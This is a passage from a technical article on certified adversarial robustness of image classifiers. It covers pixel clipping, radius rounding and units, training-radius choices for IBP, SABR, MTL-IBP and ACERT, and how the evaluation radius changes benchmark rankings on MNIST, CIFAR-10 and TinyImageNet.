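A perturbation of 0.3 could take a black pixel from 0 to anything between −0.3 and 0.3, but nothing in an image is darker than black. Clipping removes the impossible part. The program calculates x − ε and x + ε for each pixel value x, then replaces a lower limit below 0 with 0 and an upper limit above 1 with 1. For ε = 0.3 this gives:

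| Pixel value | Full interval | Clipped interval | Width before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.6, 0.3 |

In IBP, the width of each first-layer interval is a weighted sum of these input widths, so clipping halves every first-layer interval when the image is purely black and white. Suppose a unit adds one black pixel and one white pixel, subtracts 0.6 and applies a ReLU. Clipping narrows the range of the ReLU's input from [−0.2, 1.0] to [0.1, 0.7]. The ReLU doesn't change positive inputs, so a method that uses linear bounds can represent the unit exactly over the clipped range.

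The final bound may improve by much less than half. In the bound of Wong and colleagues, each pixel adds a penalty for moving in its more harmful direction, equal to ε times how strongly the bound depends on that pixel. Their method also accepts other input sets if it can bound the corresponding penalty. With clipping, the penalty disappears for a black pixel if the harmful direction is darker, and for a white pixel if it is lighter. All other black and white pixels keep the full penalty. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, so a network that recognizes a digit by where its strokes are is most vulnerable to the strokes fading and the background brightening, and clipping allows both changes. Clipping helps with white pixels that count against the predicted class and with black pixels where that class would normally have a stroke, such as the black pixel in the first section's example,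 where clipping raised the safe radius from 0.029 to 0.067.

Clipping matters most on MNIST, because the radius is large and most pixels are near black or white. At a radius of 0.3, clipping shortens the interval for the 154 of 256 grey levels closest to black or white. On CIFAR-10, it shortens the interval for only 16 levels at 8/255 and four at 2/255, so only photographs with large areas of pure black or white can benefit much from clipping.

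In convex_adversarial, clipping is off by default (the option is `bounded_input`). The algorithm Wong and colleagues published also starts from the full, unclipped interval. Wong and Kolter describe the clipped version as adding a [0,1] box. That range is correct for images in pixel space, but dividing CIFAR-10 values by 0.225 makes the valid range 4.4 units wide.

Clipping normalized values to [0,1] would be a mistake. A black MNIST pixel is −0.42 after normalization, so its clipped interval would start at 0 and exclude the pixel's own value. The program would then certify a set that does not contain the original image.

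Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing do not normally clip the perturbation region to the valid pixel range. Their formulas give the same radius in every direction, including towards images with invalid pixel values. Clipping also does not make interval methods useful for large ℓ2 radii because, as Mao and colleagues note, a box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 includes every possible image even after clipping.

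An unclipped certificate is stronger than a clipped one, because the full ball contains the clipped ball. Clipping might therefore explain a small lead by a method that clips, but not a lead by a method that doesn't. The additional guarantee has little practical value, however, because an image file cannot store a pixel darker than black or lighter than white.

A paper's definition of the allowed perturbations may not show whether its code clips perturbed images to the valid pixel range. Croce and colleagues define the perturbations by their norm alone, but the perturbed images in their software's sample output have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 because the attack stays within the valid range. The definitions in Mao and colleagues and in Kaulen and colleagues also omit pixel limits, so they do not show whether the verifiers clip.

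Whether the attack and the certificate cover the same set of inputs also matters. If the certificate covers only clipped inputs and the attack does not clip, the attack may succeed with images whose pixel values are outside the valid range. Accuracy under attack could then be lower than certified accuracy even though both programs work correctly. If instead the certificate covers the full ball and the attack clips, certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack.

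### Rounding

Some authors write 8/255 as 0.031 and 2/255 as 0.0078. The exact values are about 0.03137 and 0.00784, so the rounded radii are 1.2% and 0.5% too small. In grey levels, the rounded radii are 7.905 and 1.989 instead of 8 and 2.

Rounding the radius has little effect on certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.28% and a certified accuracy of 35.41%, an average loss of 2.4 points per grey level. At that rate, rounding to 0.031 would add about 0.2 points. For their 2/255 network, rounding to 0.0078 would add less than 0.1 points. These effects are much smaller than that of a missed conversion, but 0.2 points could change the order of the five best methods in the benchmark at 8/255, which score between 35.11% and 35.41%.

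Rounding down has a larger effect on which saved images the certificate covers. In an 8-bit file, a radius of 0.0078 allows changes of only one level instead of two, so each colour value away from black and white can take three values instead of five. A radius of 0.031 allows changes of up to seven levels instead of eight. Rounding up to 0.0079 and 0.0314 avoids the problem and makes the certificates very slightly stronger than the standard ones.

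Rounding also matters after the radius is converted to normalized units. With a standard deviation of 0.225, a radius of 0.0348 is 1.997 grey levels and 0.0349 is 2.002. Croce and colleagues avoid most rounding error by writing 8/255 as a fraction in their code, and they give ImageNet's 4/255 to ten decimal places. The MNIST radii of 0.1 and 0.3 need no rounding.

### Rules that fix the units

RobustBench prevents most confusion about units by giving every network the same kind of input. Its example code passes the same images, with values from 0 to 1, to several networks, so any normalization has to happen inside the network. Its ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues list custom input normalization among the reasons why other people's networks are slow to reuse.

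After an attack at 8/255, the attack software also prints the largest change to any value, 0.03137, and the minimum and maximum of the perturbed images. If someone had normalized the images first, the minimum and maximum would no longer be 0 and 1. The maintainers run the standard attacks themselves instead of relying on the submitted figures. None of this checks a certificate, but a verifier could take the same inputs and print the same values.

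Some libraries define the normalization constants as part of the dataset. The training library robustness requires a mean and a standard deviation for each dataset, and its documentation uses CIFAR-10 as an example. Readers therefore know where to find the constants, but an experiment may not have used the values in the documentation's example.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, replaces the radius with an explicit description of the inputs. According to *VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), each problem consists of a network, a time limit, and a property with a precondition and a postcondition. For image robustness, the precondition lists a lower and an upper limit for every input value, and the postcondition requires the correct class to keep the highest score. Every team's program receives the same problem because the network and the property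 are supplied in standard file formats, ONNX and VNN-LIB respectively.

With this arrangement, the verifier's own conventions no longer affect the set. Every verifier solves the clipped problem if the file gives a black pixel the limits 0 and 0.3, and the unclipped problem if the limits are −0.3 and 0.3. The limits are in the units of the network's input, so whoever writes them has to convert the radius if the network file does not include normalization, and can make a mistake in doing so. The comparison between verifiers would still be fair, because they would all solve the same wrong problem, but it would be misleading to compare the results with a paper that used the same stated radius.

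### Checking a paper

The radius value in the code is often the quickest clue to how the program has scaled the images when it applies the radius, because the value depends on that scaling.

| Scale of the images | Number for a true 2/255 | Number for a true 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0314 |
| Values from −1 to 1 | 0.0157 | 0.0627 |
| CIFAR-10, larger standard deviations | 0.030 to 0.032 | 0.120 to 0.129 |
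| CIFAR-10, smaller standard deviations | 0.039 | 0.155 to 0.157 |
| Divided by 0.225 | 0.0349 | 0.139 |

The number alone can mislead. A value of 0.031 could be 8/255 in pixel space or roughly 2/255 after normalization with the larger set. A value of 0.0157 could be 2/255 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 4/255 in pixel space, the usual ImageNet radius for attacks. The following checks help to tell such cases apart:

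- Find the actual normalization constants. In the PyTorch forum thread *Normalization in the mnist example*, a contributor explains that a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 are quite often used for many datasets in place of calculated values.
- See where normalization happens. If it is the network's first layer, the radius should be in pixel space. If it is in the code that loads the images, the radius should be larger by the factor in the table.
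- Print the input limits for one mid-grey pixel and one black pixel, then undo the normalization. Half the width of the mid-grey interval is the true radius, and the lower limit of the black pixel shows whether the program clips. This also works on a VNN-LIB file. For example, a half-width of 0.127 in a red channel with a standard deviation of 0.2470 is 8/255.
- Attack the network at the stated radius in pixel space, with clipping. If its accuracy falls below the certified accuracy on the same images, then the certificate, its radius or its units must be wrong, apart from the small failure rate that randomized smoothing allows.
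- If the code is not public, compare the accuracies with those of similar networks at a known radius, as with the attack results for CIFAR-10 above. This can expose an error of a factor of four, but not a rounded radius or the wrong one of the two CIFAR-10 sets.

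## Training at one radius and testing at another

Code for certified training often contains two different radii even when the units are right. For example, Gowal et al. and Mao et al. both report MNIST results at a radius of 0.1 for networks trained at a radius of 0.2. They chose the larger training radius on purpose, because it affects how many of a network's predictions can be certified. Two methods' results at the same evaluation radius can therefore differ partly because they used different training radii.

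### Training, attack and propagated radius

IBP training computes the loss from the worst network scores that the intervals allow, which are the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. The training radius is the size of the perturbations this loss covers. Gowal and colleagues start at a radius of zero, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and gradually raise it to the training radius. Without this gradual increase, no network they trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 got beyond 11.35% accuracy, about the level of guessing.

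Methods that search for adversarial examples during training also have an attack radius, the distance within which they search. Methods that use IBP have a propagated radius, the half-width of the box they propagate through the network. Plain IBP training has only a propagated radius and standard adversarial training has only an attack radius, and in both cases that radius equals the training radius.

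SABR and MTL-IBP both combine an attack with a box, and the attack and box radii can differ. SABR first attacks the image within the training radius ε. It then applies IBP only to a small box around the resulting adversarial example, with radius λε for a fraction λ fixed in advance. MTL-IBP computes one loss from an adversarial example and another from IBP over the full box, then adds them with weights 1 − α and α. The table shows the radii that Mao and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at an evaluation radius of 2/255.

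| Method | Training radius | Attack radius | Propagated radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 2/255 | – |
| IBP | 2/255 | – | 2/255 |
| SABR | 3/255 | 3/255 | 0.3/255 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |

For a colour value at grey level 100, the verifier will later check everything from 98 to 102, and IBP training propagates exactly that interval. SABR might move the value to 102.7 and propagate the interval from 102.4 to 103, which does not overlap the verifier's. MTL-IBP propagates 98 to 102, but it also trains on an adversarial example in which the value can lie anywhere from 96 to 104.

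At this evaluation radius, SABR also multiplies the intervals by 0.8 after every ReLU. The benchmark's network has six ReLU layers, and 0.8⁶ is about 0.26, so this step alone could shrink the final intervals to about a quarter of their width. The propagated radius of 0.3/255 therefore overstates how much perturbation SABR's loss covers.

### Why the certificate stays valid

A verifier takes only the trained network, an image and the evaluation radius as input, so its proof holds regardless of the training radius, the attack radius or λ.

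This matters most for SABR, because its loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A low SABR loss therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust. After training, a verifier that covers the whole evaluation ball has to prove it.

However, putting less weight on the full box during training can make the proof harder to find. For the network in the original MTL-IBP paper, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy at 2/255 of 51.35% with a quick incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. In their own experiments at this radius, complete verification took an average of 7 seconds per image for IBP networks and 52 seconds for SABR networks. A comparison that used only a quick verifier would put SABR and MTL-IBP at a disadvantage.

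### Room to spare on test images

A larger training radius provides a safety margin for images that the network has not seen. If a network is provably robust at radius r around a training image, it is also provably robust at radius r − d around any image within distance d of it, in the same norm, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. For a test image 0.05 away, training robustness at r = 0.1 guarantees robustness only at 0.05, while r = 0.2 guarantees it at 0.15, which is above an evaluation radius of 0.1.

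Real test digits are usually much farther than 0.2 from any training digit, so this argument does not directly explain the results on MNIST. The general idea still applies, because a network that only just meets the requirement on its training images will miss it on many new ones. Training at a larger radius than the test radius leaves some margin. Gowal and colleagues chose larger training radii for this reason, saying that they produce robust networks that generalize better.

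Training at a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found that IBP training pushes many ReLUs to output zero for every permitted input, because this tightens the intervals. These units contribute nothing, so the network loses capacity. A larger radius widens the intervals and presumably strengthens this effect. On MNIST, a network trained at a radius of 0.4 also has to learn to ignore the changes that led people to relabel digits in the study by Tramèr and colleagues.

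Gowal and colleagues tested the trade-off most directly. On MNIST, they trained networks of three sizes at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then measured the accuracy of all twelve at radii from 0 to 0.45. They repeated the experiment with adversarial training and, for two network sizes, with the method of Wong and colleagues. The table gives the training radius with the lowest verified error at each evaluation radius.

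| Evaluation radius | IBP: training radius | Clean error | Verified error | Wong and colleagues' method: training radius | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.06% | 2.23% | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.66% | 4.48% | 0.2 | 3.22% | 7.27% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.66% | 8.05% | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.66% | 14.88% | – | – | – |

IBP performed best with a training radius above the evaluation radius wherever the experiment included one. The same was true of adversarial training, measured by its error under attack. For the method of Wong and colleagues, the best training radius always equaled the evaluation radius.

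The clean errors explain the difference, because a network's verified error can never be lower than its clean error. With Wong and colleagues' method, the network trained at radius 0.2 misclassified 3.22% of clean digits. The network trained at the smaller radius had a verified error of 3.01% at 0.1, so the first network could not have matched it there, however much slack it had. With IBP, doubling the training radius from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the clean error by only 0.6 points, which left room for the slack to lower the verified error. Whether a larger training radius helps therefore depends on how much it raises the clean error under the method used.

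### Common choices on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Shi and colleagues write that the training radius is usually equal to the largest test radius or slightly above it. Their main MNIST training radius is 0.4, taken from earlier work. They also compare their method with CROWN-IBP, which mixes IBP with tighter linear bounds while the radius is increasing. The training radius also affects this mix, because the weight on the tighter bounds is 1 minus the ratio of the current radius to the training radius. When the current radius reaches 0.2, the weight is 0.5 if the training radius is 0.4, but only 0.33 if it is 0.3.

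Shi and colleagues' best-known result at an evaluation radius of 0.3 probably comes from networks trained at a radius of 0.4. Mao and colleagues quote the result as 97.67% clean accuracy and 93.10% certified accuracy. That clean accuracy matches the average clean error of 2.33% that Shi and colleagues report for five networks trained at 0.4.

In the benchmark, Mao and colleagues used a training radius of 0.3 for the same task and reached a clean accuracy of 98.54% and a certified accuracy of 93.80%. When they ran the earlier settings in their own code, the certified accuracy was 93.18%, so most of the improvement came from the change in settings rather than the code. Without the penalty they had added on large weights, the clean accuracy was still 98.52% and the certified accuracy 93.56%. The smaller training radius is therefore a plausible reason for much of the gain in clean accuracy, although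 other details of training changed too. If so, a training radius of 0.4 was larger than this network needed.

The usual margin is smaller on CIFAR-10. In an appendix, Gowal and colleagues give a training radius 10% above the evaluation radius, which would be 2.2/255 and 8.8/255 for evaluation at 2/255 and 8/255, but in the main text they describe the training and evaluation radii as equal. The 10% margin also applies to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where the evaluation radius is 0.01. The larger training radii are a better first choice for reproducing these results, because the appendix describes the training in more detail.

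### Smaller boxes and larger attacks

Shrinking the box, as SABR does, solves a different problem from increasing the training radius. IBP intervals are often too wide, and the excess grows from layer to layer, so a loss over the full box penalizes the network for errors that could never occur. This over-regularization lowers both clean and certified accuracy. A smaller box reduces the over-regularization, and placing the box around an adversarial example keeps training focused on a part of the ball where the network is weak.

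Mao and colleagues report that, at 2/255, SABR has a clean accuracy of 77.86% and a certified accuracy of 63.61%, compared with 67.49% and 55.99% for IBP. These figures do not isolate the effect of the box, because SABR also had a larger training radius and some weight on the ordinary loss. When the researchers varied λ separately to shrink the box, both accuracies rose at first. Then clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell sharply, because the verifier could no longer prove robustness for enough inputs.

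The value of λ is hard to interpret without the training radius. Mao and colleagues used the following settings for SABR:

| Evaluation radius | Training radius | λ | Propagated radius | Share of the evaluation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 80% |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 3/255 | 0.1 | 0.3/255 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 | 70% |

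Relative to the evaluation radius, SABR's boxes are the same size at MNIST 0.1 and MNIST 0.3, even though λ is half as large at 0.1. Only the CIFAR-10 setting at 2/255 differs substantially.

MTL-IBP reduces over-regularization by giving the IBP loss a small weight. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the loss from the adversarial example has 99 times the weight of the IBP loss. Doubling the attack radius to 4/255 further increases the adversarial loss's share of the total, because searching a larger region finds examples with a higher loss. Kaulen and colleagues compare the effect to that of SABR's shrinking after each ReLU. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues set α to 0.5 and left the attack radius equal to the evaluation radius.

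Training a network with an attack radius of 4/255 does not guarantee its robustness at 4/255. The attack radius is only the maximum size of the perturbations searched for errors during training. Reading it as the certified radius would overstate the guarantee by a factor of two.

### A separate radius for each image

All the methods so far use the same training radius for every image. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) argue that this is wasteful, because some images are much easier to protect than others. Their method, ACERT, gives each image its own training radius, the largest at which IBP can currently certify it, up to a fixed cap. An image that the network misclassifies gets a radius of zero and contributes an ordinary loss.

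To find the radius, the method calculates how far the upper limit of the best rival class exceeds the lower limit of the correct class. Call this gap R. It is negative when the certificate succeeds, and it rises with the radius ε, so the largest certifiable radius is where R reaches zero. A standard root-finding routine usually gets there in two to four steps, each of which needs another pass of IBP. If w stands for the network's weights, the certified radius then changes with the weights at the rate

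∂ε/∂w = −(∂R/∂w) / (∂R/∂ε).

The denominator is positive, so any small change to the weights that lowers R at the current radius also increases the radius. In practice, ACERT minimizes the usual classification loss at that point instead of R.

On CIFAR-10, the cap was 8.8/255, again 10% above a standard radius. Nurlanov and colleagues compared ACERT with their own version of Shi and colleagues' method, which uses a fixed radius. Both used the same architecture, verifier and range of weights on the clean loss. At a clean accuracy of 75%, the average certified radius was 18% of the cap for ACERT (about 1.6 grey levels) and 9% for the fixed-radius method (about 0.8). On TinyImageNet, at a clean accuracy of 38%, the averages were 14% and 7% of the cap.

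This is fairly good evidence that a radius per image helps, because the two methods differ in little else. But average radius and certified accuracy are different measures. If 20% of the images had a certified radius of 8/255, they alone would bring the average to slightly more than 18% of the cap. The ACERT network with 75% clean accuracy can therefore have an IBP-certified accuracy of at most about 20% at 8/255. Networks built for that radius reach about 35%, with a clean accuracy close to 50%. ACERT's advantage at this point of the trade-off is on a measure that also counts small certified radii, and the standard tables would not show it.

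### Tuning the training radius

In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues trained at twice the evaluation radius for MNIST at 0.1 and at the evaluation radius itself for MNIST at 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and TinyImageNet. They tuned the training radius only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they tried 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the evaluation radius. SABR and STAPS, a related method that also uses small boxes, did best with 1.5, and the other six methods did best with 1. The attack radius was not tuned and differed from the training radius only for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

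Kaulen and colleagues let the multiplier range from 1 to 2 and the multiplier for the attack radius range from 1 to 3. An automatic search tuned both along with the learning rate, the loss weights and other settings, using 300 trials per method on each benchmark. To get a range of good compromises between clean and certified accuracy, the search kept every network that no other network beat on both. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained.

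The multiplier was one of the most influential settings for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, and Kaulen and colleagues report that larger values gave higher certified accuracy. It strongly affected the trade-off for SABR on all the benchmarks they analysed, and it mattered for MTL-IBP on many of them. The table shows the multipliers of selected networks, with clean and certified accuracy in brackets.

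| Benchmark | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 1.248 (75.26, 54.29) | 1.025 (71.40, 55.54) | 1 (69.18, 55.99) |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | SABR | 1.144 (83.10, 60.03) | 1.547 (81.96, 64.11) | 1.527 (79.90, 64.49) |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1.079 (81.54, 62.82) | 1.174 (79.87, 64.54) | 1.168 (79.10, 64.61) |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 1.008 (62.20, 28.33) | 1 (56.87, 32.83) | 1.467 (50.98, 35.35) |
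| CIFAR-10 8/255 | SABR | 1.457 (59.12, 28.68) | 1.481 (58.12, 31.55) | 1 (54.93, 34.96) |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 1 (58.82, 32.55) | 1 (55.03, 34.72) | 1.102 (51.87, 35.74) |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 1.403 (34.24, 20.79) | 1 (32.12, 21.60) | 1.027 (31.92, 21.82) |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | SABR | 1.463 (42.27, 23.13) | 1.267 (42.10, 27.42) | 1.777 (40.61, 28.86) |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 1.294 (39.80, 30.45) | – | 1.295 (39.75, 30.67) |

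The IBP networks at 8/255 fit the reported trend. The last two are the most informative to compare, because their final weights on the clean loss are similar, about 0.50 and 0.46. (Each figure is the starting weight multiplied by the fraction set in the search.) The network trained with a multiplier of 1.467, a radius of 11.7/255, had certified accuracy 2.5 points higher and clean accuracy 5.9 points lower than the one trained with a multiplier of 1. The learning rate and training schedule also differed, so the multiplier may not account for all of either difference.

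Among the listed IBP networks on TinyImageNet, the one with the largest multiplier has the lowest certified accuracy, contrary to the trend. It was also trained with the most weight on the clean loss, about 0.93 compared with 0.87 or 0.88 for the other two, which probably cancelled the effect of the larger radius. Three selected networks cannot refute a trend estimated from hundreds of trials, but they show that the multiplier alone does not predict a network's certified accuracy.

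Among the SABR networks at 8/255, the one with the highest certified accuracy has the smallest training-radius multiplier but also the largest λ, at 0.5 compared with 0.305 and 0.336 for the others. If λ is a fraction of the training radius, the propagated radii are 3.6/255, 4.0/255 and 4.0/255. The last two networks would then propagate boxes of the same size, yet their certified accuracies differ by 3.4 points. Their attack-radius multipliers are 2.736 and 1.345, and this difference may matter more here than the training radius.

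Kaulen and colleagues describe the attack multiplier only as a factor that scales ε, so it could apply to either the evaluation radius or the training radius. For the middle SABR network at 2/255, the multiplier of 2.85 would give an attack radius of 5.7/255 in the first case and 8.8/255 in the second. Stating the resulting radii in grey levels would remove the ambiguity.

### Fair baselines

A baseline trained at the evaluation radius may be weaker than it needs to be. This could have contributed to the largest improvement that Kaulen and colleagues found, which was for SABR on TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues had trained SABR at exactly 1/255 and obtained a clean accuracy of 30.58% and a certified accuracy of 20.96%. Kaulen and colleagues multiplied the training radius by 1.777, changed other settings, and obtained 40.61% and 28.86%. For MTL-IBP on the same dataset, clean accuracy rose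 from 35.97% to 39.75% and certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%, and Kaulen and colleagues name the scaled radii and a smaller α as the most important changes.

The fixed radius does not explain every weak baseline, however. IBP on TinyImageNet improved from 26.77% to 32.12% and from 19.82% to 21.60% with a multiplier of 1. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both studies got their highest certified accuracy for IBP, 55.99%, with equal training and evaluation radii. Both also preferred a multiplier of about 1.5 for SABR in that setting, so the three values that Mao and colleagues tried were enough to find a good one.

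None of these comparisons varies only the multiplier. Kaulen and colleagues tested α in MTL-IBP this way, trying 20 values with all other settings fixed. A similar test of the training radius would show how much it contributes to the gain on TinyImageNet. Until someone runs one, the safest policy is to tune the multiplier for every method with the same number of trials. Tuning it only for a new method would give that method an unfair advantage, and fixing it at 1 for all methods would favour those that do well when trained at the test radius.

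More tuning also makes the reported results more optimistic. For each evaluation radius, Gowal and colleagues chose the training radius with the lowest verified error on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set, to compare their results with earlier ones. The certificates remain valid for those test images, but certified accuracy is likely to be lower on new images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the training images, every method had a worse trade-off on the test set at 2/255.

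### One network or several

The MNIST table from Gowal and colleagues gives results for two networks at four test radii. The entries at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have the same training radius and the same clean error of 1.66%, so they almost certainly come from a single network. The entry at 0.1 comes from another, with a clean error of 1.06%.

No single network achieves all four results. The network trained at radius 0.4 has a verified error at 0.1 of at least 2.23%, because that was the best result at 0.1, and at most 4.48%, because that is its error at the larger radius of 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 is weaker at larger radii, and its verified error at 0.3 is at least 8.05%.

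Reporting results from a separate network for each radius and from a single network at several radii are both legitimate. The first shows what a method can achieve when its user knows the radius in advance, while the second shows how a network's protection fades as perturbations grow. The CIFAR-10 results for Lipschitz networks mostly come from a single network tested at several radii, while papers on ℓ∞ training usually have a different network for 2/255 and 8/255. If two rows have identical clean accuracies, they probably share a network.

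A comparison can show a large but meaningless gap if it mixes networks trained for the test radius with networks trained for a different one. The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 cannot be higher than that. Their MTL-IBP network for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 64.41%. If one paper reported the first network at both radii and another reported a separate network for each, the method would appear at least ten points worse at 2/255 in the first paper.

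## How the choice of radius changes which method looks best

Even when every method is carefully tuned, the evaluation radius strongly affects which one seems best. In the 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, MTL-IBP certifies 8.42 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than plain IBP at 2/255, but only 0.13 points more at 8/255. A paper that reported only one of these radii could therefore show either a large advance or a tie, depending on which it used.

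This benchmark shows the effect of the radius most clearly because one team trained all the networks with the same code and architecture, tuned each method, and used the same verifier. The table gives certified accuracies.

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26% | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21% | 93.90% | 57.11% | 32.59% | 22.14% |
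| SABR | 98.40% | 93.68% | 63.61% | 35.34% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 98.52% | 93.95% | 61.27% | 35.25% | 21.58% |
| STAPS | 98.47% | 93.64% | 64.21% | 35.11% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37% | 93.90% | 64.41% | 35.41% | 27.73% |

(TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. STAPS does the same, but starts from a small box like SABR's.)

MTL-IBP's lead over IBP is also large on TinyImageNet, at 7.91 points, but it is only about a tenth of a point on MNIST at either radius, so a small radius does not guarantee a large gap. On MNIST at 0.1, even the weakest method certifies more than 98% of the digits, which leaves little room for a lead.

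### Differences between training runs

Mao and colleagues also trained each method three times with different random seeds. The averages show which of MTL-IBP's leads over IBP are larger than the variation between runs.

| Setting | Lead in the main results | Average lead over three runs | Standard deviation, IBP | Standard deviation, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
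| MNIST 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 8.42 | 8.68 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 7.91 | 7.62 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Only the leads on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet are clearly real. At 8/255, even the order of the methods depends on the seed. STAPS ranks fifth of the six methods in the main results but has the highest average, 35.32%.

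Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw when training each method with three seeds. This rule is sensible for CIFAR-10 but probably too strict for MNIST at radius 0.1, where results vary much less. TAPS leads IBP there by an average of 0.25 points, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03. The lead is probably real, although it amounts to 25 of the 10,000 test digits.

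### Methods that change places

CROWN-IBP beats IBP by 1.12 points at 2/255 and loses to it by 2.69 points at 8/255. The loss at 8/255 is well established, since the average gap over three runs is 2.50 points and neither method's standard deviation is above 0.3. CROWN-IBP's lead at 2/255 is less certain because it averages 1.37 points, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.7.

Kaulen and colleagues' retuned networks show the same reversal. At 2/255, certified accuracy is 60.94% for CROWN-IBP and 55.99% for IBP, while at 8/255 it is 34.41% for CROWN-IBP and 35.35% for IBP. CROWN-IBP's lead at 2/255 is now much larger, and its deficit at 8/255 is smaller. Tuning may not explain all of this, because on CIFAR-10 they used a slower version of CROWN-IBP, without Xu and colleagues' shortcut for bounding the loss.

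Two older methods, COLT and IBP-R, show a larger reversal. COLT combines adversarial search with bounds tighter than IBP's, and IBP-R adds a penalty based on IBP bounds to adversarial training. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) compared both with IBP in *Certified Training*, the paper that introduced SABR.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
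| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |

COLT and IBP-R score 7.7 and 9.1 points higher than IBP at 2/255, but 7.5 and 7.1 points lower at 8/255. The figures for the three older methods come from separate papers that used different code and verifiers, which could explain some of the gaps. These differences in setup are unlikely to be the main cause, though, because they would have to help COLT and IBP-R at one radius and hurt them at the other.

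SABR's advantage depends on the baseline as well as the radius. It leads IBP by 10.0 points at 2/255 and 0.2 at 8/255, and COLT by 2.3 points at 2/255 and 7.6 at 8/255. Comparing it with IBP at the smaller radius and COLT at the larger one would show a large gain at both, but its gains over the best earlier method at each radius are 0.9 and 0.2 points.

### Why the radius favours different methods

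Certified training makes proofs easier by restricting the network, but this restriction also lowers clean accuracy. Methods that restrict the network less do better at small radii, where a lightly restricted network can still be verified. They lose this advantage at large radii, where a network needs strong restriction to be certified at all.

One measure of this restriction is propagation tightness, the width of the exact output range divided by the width that IBP calculates. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden values h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and output y = h₁ + h₂. The second input cancels, so y = 2x₁. If each input can change by up to ε, y can change by up to 2ε. IBP gives each hidden value a half-width of 2ε and adds them to get 4ε, because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently. The tightness is 2ε/4ε = 0.5. If h₂ were x₁ + x₂, nothing would cancel and the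 tightness would be 1.

High tightness therefore requires a network in which the effects of an input along different paths rarely cancel, and few combinations of weights satisfy this. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates the expected tightness of a two-layer linear network with random weights. This tightness falls with the square root of the number of hidden units and is only about 0.056 with 500 units. It also falls exponentially with depth. Scaling the weights does not help, since it changes both widths by the same factor. A tight network is very different from a randomly initialised one, and training has to use much of the network's capacity to make it tight.

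The effect of low tightness depends on the radius. Suppose the first network above classifies an image correctly as long as y falls by less than 0.1. At 2/255, IBP calculates a half-width of 8/255, or 0.031, and proves the image robust. At 8/255, the half-width is 32/255, or 0.125, and the proof fails, even though y can fall by at most 0.063.

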